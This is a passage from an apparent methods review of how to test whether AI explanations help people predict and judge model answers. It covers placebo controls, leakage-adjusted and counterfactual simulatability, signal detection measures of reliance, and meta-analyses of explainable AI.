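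Length, fluency and layout should be the same in both conditions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) limited their explanations of electricity forecasts to six bullet points and 200 words. They also ran a placebo test and found that confidence rose because a text was present, not because of its content. Their judges were two language models, so this is only a reason to test the same thing with people.

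Sieker and colleagues' experiment with color-blind VQA systems had no placebo group. Explanations raised the ratings of every ability, but the experiment can't show whether people were responding to color words such as "green" or to a longer reply. A placebo group could have seen the same answers followed by "because that is what the picture shows".

### A score next to the explanation

*Believing without Seeing* tested another kind of information, a score shown to users for how good an explanation is. Participants judged a vision-language model's answers without seeing the image, as a blind user would have to. The researchers developed two scores, both between 0 and 1.

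Visual Fidelity measures whether the explanation describes the image correctly. GPT-4o, a more capable model, turns the visual details in the explanation into yes/no questions, then looks at the image and answers them:

Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. GPT-4o first blanks out any answers that the explanation mentions. A text model then estimates, for each possible answer, the probability that the explanation implies it:

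Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies the model's answer) / sum of P(explanation implies the answer) over all possible answers

In one example, the question is what time of day a photograph shows. The model answers "noon" and mentions shadows that suggest a high sun, but the right answer is "afternoon". GPT-4o confirms half of the details, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and another option with 0.01, so Contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. The researchers also multiplied the two scores, which gives about 0.29 in this example.

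The questions came from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. From each dataset, the researchers chose 100 questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Each condition had 30 new participants per dataset, who judged ten answers each, for 300 annotations. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "unsure", and could respond only after a timed delay long enough for reading. A right judgment earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "unsure" changed nothing.

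One control group saw the explanation without a score. Another saw it with a random number, under the same label as the product score: the AI's confidence that the explanation is correct. This is a well-matched placebo, though the researchers used it only for A-OKVQA. The published percentages imply the counts in the first six rows below:

| A-OKVQA | Explanation only | With random score | With product score |
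|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 118 | 104 | 122 |
| Right answers rejected | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| Right answers, unsure | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 91 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 44 | 50 | 69 |
| Wrong answers, unsure | 15 | 24 | 13 |
| Published accuracy | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Published over-reliance | 60.7% | 50.7% | 45.3% |

With the product score, accuracy was 11.1 points higher and over-reliance 15.4 points lower than with the explanation alone. The random number did not improve accuracy, so the gain in accuracy depended on the information in the score. But over-reliance was 10 points lower with the random number too. Those participants accepted fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones, which suggests that any number between 0 and 1 may make people more cautious. With only 150 wrong answers per group, the margin of error on that 10-point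 drop is about 11 points, so the drop may instead be due to chance.

### What to do with "unsure"

The published accuracy excludes "unsure" responses, which is defensible because someone who is unsure hasn't made a mistake and may ask someone else. But a group can then look more accurate by deciding only the easy cases. This matters little for the main comparison, since 8.7% of responses were "unsure" with the explanation alone and 9.3% with the product score. Over all 300 annotations, correct judgments rose from 54.0% to 63.7%, a gain of 9.7 points instead of 11.1.

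The effect on over-reliance is larger. The published rate divides by all 150 wrong answers, including those where people were unsure, so each "unsure" response lowers it. People who saw a random number were unsure 14.3% of the time. If "unsure" responses are excluded here too, over-reliance is 67.4% with the explanation alone, 60.3% with the random number and 49.6% with the product score. The random number then accounts for 7 points of an 18-point drop, compared with 10 of 15 in the published rates. A study that offers an "unsure" option should report all the counts so that readers can calculate both rates.

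A supplementary study shows how much can depend on this option. Participants judged each answer three times: first on its own, then with the explanation, and finally with a score as well. These are the pooled results of the seven groups that worked on A-OKVQA:

| What people had seen | Unsure | Accuracy when they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 71% | 59% |
| Answer and explanation | 24% | 61% |
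| Answer, explanation and score | 7% | 63% |

After seeing the explanation, people were much more willing to decide but barely more accurate when they did. But the three judgments always came in the same order and only the third counted toward the bonus, so people had little reason to commit earlier. In the main study, where people judged each answer once, only 8.7% of responses were "unsure" when the same answer and explanation were shown. A group that judged three times without receiving new information would show how much of the change came from repetition and the bonus.

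### Labels, numbers and descriptions

To find out whether the wording around a score matters, the researchers showed the same numbers under different labels:

| Accuracy, A-OKVQA | Labeled as Visual Fidelity | Labeled as Contrastiveness | Labeled as AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity score | 62.9% | Not tested | 61.3% |
| Contrastiveness score | Not tested | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Product of the two | 67.5% | 68.5% | 70.2% |

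They conclude that users respond to the numbers, not the labels. No single difference between labels exceeds its margin of error of about 8 points, but with a margin that wide, the test could have missed a sizable effect. The product score beats Contrastiveness by 6.1 points under their original labels but by only 1.1 points when both appear as AI confidence, so some of the product score's apparent advantage may come from its simpler label.

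The researchers also replaced the numbers with short descriptions. For Visual Fidelity, users saw up to two details that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it had not. On A-OKVQA, accuracy was 68.6% with these descriptions and 62.9% with the number, while over-reliance was 45.3% with the descriptions and 58.7% with the number. On VizWiz, accuracy was 59.4% with the explanation alone, 64.7% with the number and 69.1% with the descriptions. For Contrastiveness, the description listed other answers that the explanation also supported, and accuracy was slightly lower than with the number (61.3% against 64.1%). Replacing numbers with descriptions tests more than presentation, because the descriptions give users information that a score of 0.50 doesn't, such as which detail failed the check.

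### Where the added information comes from

The Visual Fidelity score comes from a second model, GPT-4o, which looks at the image. GPT-4o answered 91.0% of questions correctly on the larger A-OKVQA set from which the researchers drew their 100, compared with 69.6% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the model whose answers people judged. A low score therefore gave users something like a second opinion from a better model about a picture they couldn't see. The gain of 11.1 points shows that this opinion helped, but not that the explanation itself informed anyone, since the group with the explanation alone was right only 59.1% of the time when half of the answers were correct.

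The Contrastiveness score on A-OKVQA is different because the models that calculate it read only text. When labeled as AI confidence, it raised accuracy almost as much as the product did. The explanations therefore probably contained clues to the model's errors, such as support for a rival answer, but people made little use of those clues until another model turned them into a number.

The main study had no group that saw the answer and a score but no explanation. If such a group did as well as the group that saw both the score and the explanation, designers could drop the explanation and show only the score.

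## Choosing the cases people must predict

In a prediction study, the experimenter chooses the images and questions, and this choice can decide the result in advance. If the model answers nearly every question correctly, participants can predict its answers by answering the questions themselves. If an explanation includes the model's answer, they can copy it. If a test question is nearly the same as one they have already seen the model answer, they can repeat the earlier answer. In these cases, a high score is poor evidence that participants understand the model.

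### When people can simply answer the question

When the model is accurate, the experimenter should include more of its errors than would occur naturally, as in failure prediction. Someone who just names the color of each hydrant will then mispredict many of the model's answers, which leaves room for their predictions to improve.

The improvement need not come from explanations, though. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests on text classifiers in which language models replaced human participants. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that always predicted the correct answer would have scored 50%. Some observers received only a description of the task and the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, but still scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched all of the classifier's right answers, they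 must also have matched more than 40% of its wrong ones, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. Some items are probably hard for everyone. For example, a participant and a model may both answer "orange" when asked the color of a red hydrant photographed at dusk.

To screen out such cases, an experimenter can ask a separate group of people the same questions without mentioning the model. If these people often give the model's wrong answer, the photograph is a poor test case. A photograph of a red hydrant on a lawn is a better one if the model calls the hydrant green, because hardly anyone would give that answer themselves.

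Including extra errors also changes what the overall score means. The accuracy people would reach in ordinary use is:

everyday accuracy = share of right answers × accuracy on right answers + share of errors × accuracy on errors

Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy at predicting the model from 30% to 50% when it is wrong, but lower it from 90% to 85% when it is right. In a test with equal numbers of wrong and right answers, overall accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time in everyday use, overall accuracy there falls from 87% to about 83%. Readers need both accuracies to see this. Researchers should also give every group the same information about how often the model errs.

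### Scoring the true answer and the model's answer separately

When the model is right, its answer is also the true answer, so only its errors can show which of the two a participant knows. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, scored participants' choices against both answers in a pilot study of bird classifiers. Participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each presenting the evidence for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species, without seeing the species' names. Each of the 33 participants did this three times for each of four kinds of explanation, which makes 99 trials per kind.

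One kind came from the researchers' own classifier, IsoPartFormer. It divides the bird into parts and shows what percentage each part contributed, next to an example photograph of the species. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | IsoPartFormer | ProtoViT | Grad-CAM | PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right: trials | 49 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Picked the true species | 28 | 27 | 24 | 15 |
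| Model wrong: trials | 50 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Picked the model's species | 23 | 19 | 14 | 18 |
| Picked the true species | 15 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| Picked another species | 12 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| True species, all trials | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 25.3% |
| Model's species, all trials | 51.5% | 46.5% | 38.4% | 33.3% |

When IsoPartFormer was wrong, people picked the species it had predicted more often than the true one. Scoring picks only against the true species would count those 23 picks as failures, even though they match the model's answer. IsoPartFormer and Grad-CAM score almost the same against the true species, but they differ by 13 points against the species the model predicted.

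Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate, but their evidence is thin. They report no significance test for matches with the model's choice, and the 13-point lead over Grad-CAM is about as large as its margin of error, even if all trials were independent. The 18-point lead over PDiscoFormer is more secure. The study also had no group without explanations, and its example photographs let people compare the birds directly, which the Grad-CAM and PDiscoFormer explanations did not.

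Participants were trying to identify the true species, not predict the model's answer, and the instructions warned them that the model might favor another species. A study of predictability should ask participants which answer the model will give, and could ask separately which answer is right. Asked about the color of a red hydrant on a lawn, a participant could then predict that the model will say "green" and still give "red" as the right answer.

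In another task, failure prediction, the same people saw a single explanation and judged whether the model's hidden prediction was correct. With right and wrong predictions weighted equally, their accuracy was 64.6% with Grad-CAM and 53.4% with IsoPartFormer, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the explanations with which people most often matched the model's choice were not the best for predicting its mistakes.

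### When the explanation gives the answer away

Blanking out the answer in a rationale doesn't always prevent leakage. For example, a mention of waves and foam still reveals the answer to "Is the water calm?" Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time for multiple-choice commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leakage a fault in an explanation, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer, but leakage makes prediction accuracy hard to interpret.

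Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), requires three predictions of the model's answer for every item: one from the question alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. An item counts as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct. LAS is the average of the simulation gains for leaking and non-leaking items, with the prediction from the question alone as the baseline:

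LAS = (gain for leaking items + gain for non-leaking items) / 2

For VQA, the image belongs with the question. Here is an invented case with 100 items:

| | Leaking items | Non-leaking items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct from image and question | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Correct with the explanation too | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Gain | +25 points | −10 points | +18 points |

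The ordinary simulation gain is 18 points, but LAS is (25 − 10) / 2, or 7.5 points. The explanations helped only where they revealed the answer, and elsewhere they misled people slightly.

The adjustment changed which explanations scored best in the tests by Hase and colleagues, who used a trained language model as the observer. On the commonsense questions, the observer was most accurate (92.3%) with explanations from a model that chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation to fit it. That model's LAS was −1.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With explanations written by people, the observer was slightly less accurate (90.1%), but LAS was 14.7 points.

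Crowd workers rated leaking explanations slightly higher than others (2.58 versus 2.44 out of 5 for the commonsense questions). LAS did not correlate well with their ratings. Explanations may therefore score higher in a rating study because they give the answer away.

LAS also has weaknesses. It averages the gains for leaking and non-leaking items with equal weight, so leaking items still affect the score, and the two separate gains are more informative than their average. The non-leaking group also includes every explanation that pointed the observer to a wrong answer, which lowers that group's gain. When a VQA question has few possible answers, an item can count as leaking by luck. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", an observer who guesses from an empty explanation will be right half the time, and the item will then count as leaking.

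With human participants, the three predictions have to come from different people, because someone who has read the explanation can't forget it. Hase and colleagues did this on a small scale. Three of them played the observer for 600 items, and none saw the same item in more than one role. They agreed with the language model about leakage on 468 items. In most of the disagreements, the researchers identified the answer from the explanation but the language model did not.

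An easier check is to include an explanation that only leaks information. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tried this after replacing category names with labels such as "Class_0", a change intended to stop observers from solving the task directly. An explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for beat every real method. In a VQA study, one group could read "The model's answer is red" in place of a rationale. This group should score nearly 100%, and the closer the group with real rationales comes to that score, the more of the rationales' benefit may be due to leakage.

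### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Leakage matters less if people use the explanation of one answer to predict another. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, for written explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" when asking whether pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no", so the explanation was sensible but misleading about the model.

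For each explanation, language models wrote further questions that it seemed to settle. People then decided which answer the explanation implied, if any. They could use common sense to fill gaps but had to follow the explanation where it applied. Chen and colleagues calculated two scores from the questions for which it implied an answer:

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's / questions with an implied answer

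generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Take a VQA model that answers "yes" to "Is it raining?" about a street scene, "because people are holding open umbrellas". The experimenter asks the same question about five more pictures:

| New picture | Answer implied by the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters under umbrellas | Yes | Yes |
| Football crowd under umbrellas | Yes | Yes |
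| Sunny parade with umbrellas | Yes | Yes |
| Sunny beach with umbrellas | Yes | No |
| Empty kitchen | None | No |

The kitchen doesn't count, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The other four pictures form six pairs. If their average similarity is 0.3, generality is 0.7. Chen and colleagues measured similarity between the words of the questions, which would give a generality of zero here because the question never changes. A VQA study that varies the picture needs a measure of image similarity instead. The parade is also a useful case, because people who answered the question themselves would say "no" and fail to predict the model's answer.

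On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. This is stronger evidence against relying on ratings than Hase and Bansal's inconclusive result, because it compares explanations of the same answers by the same measure people would use to predict. But the result concerns what an explanation implies, which raters were not asked about.

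Chen and colleagues had no baseline without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly on average. If they did about as well on the new questions, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers would have matched the models' answers about 76% of the time, close to the average precision of 79.8%. When Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure therefore detects explanations that argue for an answer the model didn't choose, but this doesn't show that ordinary explanations are better than none.

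Precision also ignores questions that the explanation leaves open, and roughly 40% of the questions the language models wrote were of this kind. People don't always agree on which questions are left open. After reading an explanation that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, some people thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others did not.

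### Seven ways of changing the question

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, adds the missing baseline, but it covers only text questions. Its 28 volunteers were all university students with good English, and most used language models regularly.

Participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it and wrote down their reasoning. In a second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer in view. The researchers took 50 original questions and changed each in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one follow-up, and the other four came from fixed recipes:

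- **Replaced term:** "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- **Changed quantity:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- **Added context:** "Is this animal a good pet?" gains the information that the animal is a large wild tiger.
- **Reversed assumption:** a question about using Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as bowling pins now supposes that someone has given them the size, shape and weight of pins.

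Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The published table gives 100 questions for each type of change, which would make 700 judgments per phase. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

The gain of 2 points is smaller than that, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points. Each phase may actually have had only 350 judgments, since 50 questions changed in seven ways make 350, and nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 2%. The standard error would then be 3.7 points.

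This estimate ignores that the two phases are paired by question, which makes the comparison more precise if people tended to be right or wrong on the same questions in both. But even with 700 pairs, correctness in the two phases would have to correlate at about 0.85 for a 2-point gain to be significant. Similarities among one person's responses could make the estimate less precise.

According to the abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", and the conclusion mentions measurable gains for people. The human data don't support that wording, although the AI judges did gain considerably more. The results section's description, "modest and uneven improvements", is closer, but even a modest improvement is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small for detecting small effects.

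The increase in participants' confidence is much larger, at more than one point on the 1-to-5 scale, though their accuracy did not clearly improve. The cause of this increase is less clear, because the explanations came second and the study describes no control group that repeated the questions without them.

### How much depends on the change

The type of change mattered far more than the explanation:

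| How the follow-up was made | Answer differs from the original | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity | 39.7% | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Replaced term | 40.1% | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Added context | 34.9% | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% | +1 |
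| Reversed assumption | 53.4% | 36% | 40% | +4 |

Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%. The largest change due to explanations was 6 points, which is about one standard error even with 100 judgments per phase. The table therefore doesn't show that explanations work better for some types than for others.

The second column suggests why some types were easier, though it covers all of the study's questions, not just those that people judged. People did best on the three types for which the answer usually stayed the same. Always repeating the original answer would work fairly well on these types, scoring about 65% for added context. Some participants did reason this way when the follow-up was close to the original, and they noted that the explanation only confirmed their guess. On reversed assumptions, people scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, perhaps because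 they expected the new assumption to reverse GPT-4's answer more often than it did.

A VQA study would have the same problem if it asked "What color is the hydrant?" and then "What is the hydrant's color?" about the same photograph. Participants would repeat the first answer, and no explanation could improve their predictions. A better set of follow-ups changes the model's answer about half the time, in a mixed order so that participants can't tell in advance which ones will change it. The experimenter should also report the score for always repeating the original answer, and can run a pilot without explanations to find items that nearly everyone gets right.

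Follow-ups can also differ too much from the original question. One participant had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but the follow-up changed the conditions, and the explanation didn't indicate how GPT-4 would respond to the change. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant used a remark about free school lunch programs this way. Others focused on a detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer, and some of them abandoned a correct prediction because of it.

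### Learning about the question instead of the model

Even when the follow-up question is well chosen, an explanation may contain facts that help people answer it, and they will then predict any competent model better. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with pairs of questions about the same passage of text. An AI model made the predictions, so the result may not hold for people. Given a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning, it predicted the Llama model's answer to the second question 24.0 points more accurately. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to the Llama model.

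An explanation can help people predict a VQA model's answer just by pointing out something in the image. If it mentions a hydrant half hidden behind a parked car, anyone who had overlooked the hydrant will better predict the model's answer about its color, whichever model wrote the explanation. An experimenter can control for this by giving a second group explanations from a different model. Only the first group's advantage over the second is evidence that people learned about the tested model in particular.

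### Changed pictures

No published study appears to have run a counterfactual prediction test with human participants on a current vision-language model. *Believing without Seeing* used such a model in its user study, but participants judged an answer they could see. The 2021 experiment by Alipour and colleagues came closer, since people saw a model's answer about one image and made a prediction about another. But it used an older VQA model, and people predicted only whether the answer would be correct.

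With pictures, unlike text, an experimenter can change only the detail that an explanation cites and ask the question again. For example, if a model answers "red" because "the body of the hydrant is red", the experimenter can recolor the body black. The explanation implies that the answer will change. If the model still answers "red" because it has learned to associate hydrants with that color, people who believed the explanation will predict wrongly and be less accurate than people who never saw it.

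## Measuring whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

In a reliance test, participants see the image, the question and the model's answer, and decide whether to accept the answer. Some participants also see an explanation. This is closer to ordinary use than a prediction test, because users normally see the model's answer and have to decide whether to use it.

Rejecting the model's answer to a yes/no question such as "Is it raining?" amounts to giving the opposite answer, but a participant who rejects "red" as the color of a hydrant may still not know the right color. The experimenter should therefore also ask for the participant's own answer, preferably before showing the model's. If the model's answer comes first, a participant who accepts "red" may have followed the model or may have seen a red hydrant.

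### Four outcomes and two measures

Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental overriding | Corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance combines correct adherence (accepting right answers) and corrective overriding (rejecting wrong ones). Their total can rise because people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is usually right, the total can also rise just because people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

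Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It needs two rates:

H = right answers accepted / all right answers

F = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability (d') and the decision criterion (c) are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

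c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The theory assumes that each answer gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person accepts it if this impression is above a threshold. On average, right answers seem more likely to be right than wrong answers do. d' is the gap between the average impressions for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If d' is zero, people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. If c is negative, they lean toward accepting answers.

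Suppose one person accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, and another accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. Both have a d' of 1, but c is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. If the model is right 90% of the time, the first person makes the correct decision in 69% of cases and the second in about 87%. If the model is right half the time, the first person is still correct in 69% of cases, but the second is correct in only 62%.

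A negative c is therefore not a fault in itself. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and the model is right with probability p, the best criterion is:

best c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'

With p = 0.75 and d' = 1, the optimal criterion is about −1.1. With d' = 0.31, it is about −3.5, which in practice means accepting every answer. So if a model is usually right, people who can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones do best by always following it.

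A small sample may not give a finite d', because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, and a person who sees only four wrong answers will often accept all or none of them. Pooling everyone's decisions avoids this problem but tends to understate d' if people differ in how readily they accept answers. A probit regression that predicts acceptance from whether the answer is right, and allows for differences between people and between items, estimates d' more accurately.

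### Advice about used cars

Mishra and colleagues ran a large reliance experiment that used photographs but not VQA questions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The 240 participants, who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications such as mileage, and advice from GPT-5.1. According to three car experts, the advice was right for 12 of the 16.

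The experiment had a 2×2 design with 60 people per group. Half of the participants saw short written explanations of the advice. Independently of this, half saw only the model's overall verdict, while the others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The published results give these rates, from which d' and c follow:

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions | d' | c |
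|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

For the plainest display, people followed 56.2% of the wrong advice (100% − 43.8%), so the calculation is:

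d' = z(0.678) − z(0.562) = 0.462 − 0.156 ≈ 0.31

c = −(0.462 + 0.156) / 2 ≈ −0.31

For the richest display, z(0.774) is 0.752 and z(0.646) is 0.375, which gives a d' of 0.38 and a c of −0.56.

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of advice. The gain was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had registered (p = 0.025), but it would have been right at the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. It may also be an overestimate, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more.

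Most of the effect came from people following the advice more often. They followed right advice in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations, in 37.7% of cases compared with 40.0%, though this difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right.

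Comparing the plainest and richest displays gives a similar result. If the decisions are treated as independent, the change in c is −0.25 with a margin of error of about 0.13, so people clearly became more willing to accept advice. The change in d' is +0.07 with a margin of about 0.27, so people may have become somewhat better at spotting wrong advice, or may not have improved at all. The richest display differs from the plainest in two ways, so the effect of explanations alone is better judged by comparing the first and third rows of the table, where d' barely changes.

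When people saw that the two separate verdicts agreed, they treated this as confirmation of the advice, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Displaying the verdicts when they agreed raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Displaying them when they disagreed changed almost nothing. A VQA system that shows a heat map and a rationale side by side could have the same effect if users take agreement between the two as independent support, even though both come from one model.

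### The same behavior with a less accurate model

As in a prediction study, the overall score depends on how often the model is right. If people kept following and overriding advice at the same rates, the results would be:

| Advice is right | Plainest display | Richest display | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 55.8% | 56.4% | 50% |
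| 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% | 25% |

The richest display is 5 points better in the first row, about equal in the second and 4 points worse in the third. The two displays perform equally well when the advice is right about 47% of the time. In reality, people who noticed that most of the advice was bad would probably follow less of it, although the participants in this experiment never learned whether they had decided correctly.

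The first row also shows that every group did worse than someone who followed all the advice. Overall, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the advice hurt more often than it helped.

When a model is accurate, almost any persuasive explanation will increase the share of correct decisions, so tests of explanations with such a model should report H and F separately.

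### Explanations of image classifiers

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four methods of explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. In one task, crowd workers saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories so that people had to use the explanation. With 50 people per study, the results were:

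| Method and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | −0.39 |

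People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Each rate is uncertain by 6 to 10 points, so the ranking of the methods is unreliable. BagNet ranks near the top for birds and at the bottom for everyday objects.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. The low values of d' support the weaker claim that these explanations did little to help people spot errors. It is unclear whether they also made people more trusting, because no group judged predictions without explanations, and people may accept most predictions simply because they expect a computer to be right. The researchers left this group out because the category names were hidden, so it would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

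In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible categories and picked the one they thought was correct, so a general tendency to accept answers could not affect the result. With Grad-CAM heat maps on bird images, they picked the right species 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. In these cases, the heat maps thus helped people identify the classifier's answer but not the correct species, which fits the pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues.

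Participants nevertheless valued explanations. They would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with them, by 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how HIVE presents explanations that match image patches. HIVE's interface grouped the patches by category and hid the scores for how strongly each one matched, which the classifiers use to decide. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full version overwhelming. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply only to the simplified explanations.

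### What many experiments show on average

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, they divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. If scores vary as much as in the used-car experiment, an effect of 0.10 on this scale is a little over one percentage point.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) is the more relevant of the two meta-analyses that Mishra and colleagues cite. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone, with an effect size of 0.59. But they did only 0.07 better than people who received advice without explanations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). This second comparison used only 11 pairs of groups, and in some of them the "explanation" was just a confidence rating.

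Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the comparison with 68 pairs of groups and about 7,700 participants. Explanations added 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. However, the effect was largest in the experiments with the weakest methods:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
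| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that highlight important features, those that show similar examples and those that describe what would change the prediction.

The other meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers teams of people and AI in general and combines 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

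In one set of experiments, an AI correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 73% of the time, and people alone did so 55% of the time. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. For classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust the AI, which in this report's terms means they have a higher d'.

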